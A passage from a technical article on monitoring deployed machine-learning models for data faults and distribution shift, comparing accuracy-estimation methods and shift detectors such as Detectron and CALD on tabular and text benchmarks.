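2. Apply the same fault to labelled source rows, for example by deleting 60% of the ages and filling the gaps as the pipeline does.
3. Weight the rows so that the columns unaffected by the fault have the same distribution as in the target.
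4. Run the deployed model on these rows and compare its predictions with the known labels.

Repeating the calculation with one fault repaired gives an estimate of how much that repair would help.

Leest and colleagues added faults to real data tables whose source and target populations already differed. The next table gives the average error of the estimated accuracy, in percentage points, when the fault was missing data. Its first column covers the 12 data tables of TableShift, a public benchmark.

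| Method | TableShift | Music service | Loan defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 3.4 | 13.5 | 6.7 |
| Importance weighting | 2.6 | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| Optimal transport | 5.8 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| Faults reproduced, no weighting | 2.7 | 12.3 | 5.6 |
| Faults reproduced, with weighting | 1.7 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

The full method has the smallest error in each column, although its lead on the loan data is slight. It was not always best on other measures, such as F1 on the loan data with missing values, where assuming no change gave a smaller error.

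Leest and colleagues simulated 12 weeks at a music service, where labels arrive after 37 days, and introduced five faults to show how a team could use the estimates. In week 6, a failed join affected many rows, but repairing it would have helped the model little. In week 9, the method correctly identified a currency unit error as the most valuable fault to repair. In week 12, refreshing an outdated activity table would have lowered the model's F1.

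In week 8 the method missed a sharp fall in performance. The share of users who cancelled had nearly doubled since the week before, for reasons unrelated to the faults. The method assumes that the relation between the unaffected columns and everything else, including the label, has stayed the same, so it cannot reproduce a concept shift. Its estimates also have no guaranteed false alarm rate, and they depend on the logs. When four faults occurred together, the estimates were worse when the method had information on fewer of them.

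### Testing how easily a model can disagree with itself

Ginsberg's detector, Detectron, needs labels only for source data. It trains several new classifiers to agree with the deployed model on source data and to disagree with it on the target batch. If the target resembles the source, the two goals conflict, so the new classifiers rarely disagree with the deployed model. If the source data don't determine how to classify the target inputs, they can disagree more. The detector repeats the training 100 times on unshifted batches to set its threshold. With a batch of 50 images, it detected the shift from CIFAR-10 to a newer, slightly harder set of similar photographs 83% of the time.

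This is impractical for tabular foundation models, which do not train a separate model for each task. They learn from millions of synthetic tables, then receive a user's labelled rows together with the new rows and predict in a single pass. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, adapt the idea to two such models, TabPFN and TabICL, with a detector called CALD:

1. Set aside some labelled source rows as an anchor set.
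2. Briefly retrain the model's last layers, rewarding correct answers on the anchor set and changed answers on a batch of 128 unlabelled rows.
3. Record the loss on the anchor set after 50 training steps.
4. Repeat this with 50 unshifted batches to learn which losses are normal.
5. Do the same with the target batch, and raise an alarm if the anchor loss falls below the lowest 5% of the normal losses.

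A low loss signals a shift because the model can change its answers on rows far from the source without damaging its answers on the anchor set. If the rows were unshifted, changing the answers would also damage those on the anchor set.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the detector on 14 shifts and called a shift harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points. Seven were harmful. The table averages their published rates separately for the seven harmful shifts and the seven others.

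| Detector | Harmful shifts: alarm raised | Harmless shifts: no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| CALD on TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| CALD on TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| Highest class probability | 95% | 45% |
| Soft prediction test | 88% | 47% |
| MMD | 94% | 17% |

MMD detects nearly all harmful shifts but also raises alarms for most harmless ones. CALD on TabICL has the best balance of these detectors but still raises an alarm in 43% of the harmless cases. The model's highest class probability, a much simpler score, performs almost as well. CALD's clearest success was on a table of incomes, where the target data were easier and accuracy rose by 9.4 points. CALD never raised an alarm there, while the other three detectors always did. The published rates may overstate CALD's performance, because Nguyen and colleagues chose its learning rate using known shifted data. They report that a fixed learning rate gave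 similar average results.

Two of the 14 shifts involve text. A pretrained model first converted the text into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage. On a set of online comments, accuracy fell by 7.4 points, and MMD detected the shift in 91% of batches, the soft prediction test in 61% and CALD in at least 99%. On a set of product reviews, accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, and MMD raised an alarm in 34% of batches, the soft prediction test in 25% and CALD in 8% or 13%, depending on the model. With text, too, a test on the inputs responded to a shift that hardly affected the model.

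Nguyen and colleagues prove that a monitor based on features cannot raise alarms for exactly the shifts that cause harm. If the relation between input and label is fixed, accuracy falls only when a larger share of inputs falls in the region where the model is wrong, and the monitor cannot locate that region without target labels. CALD raised an alarm almost every time for a harmless shift in bank customers, probably because many rows moved between regions where the model was right. CALD does not cover pure label shift or concept shift.
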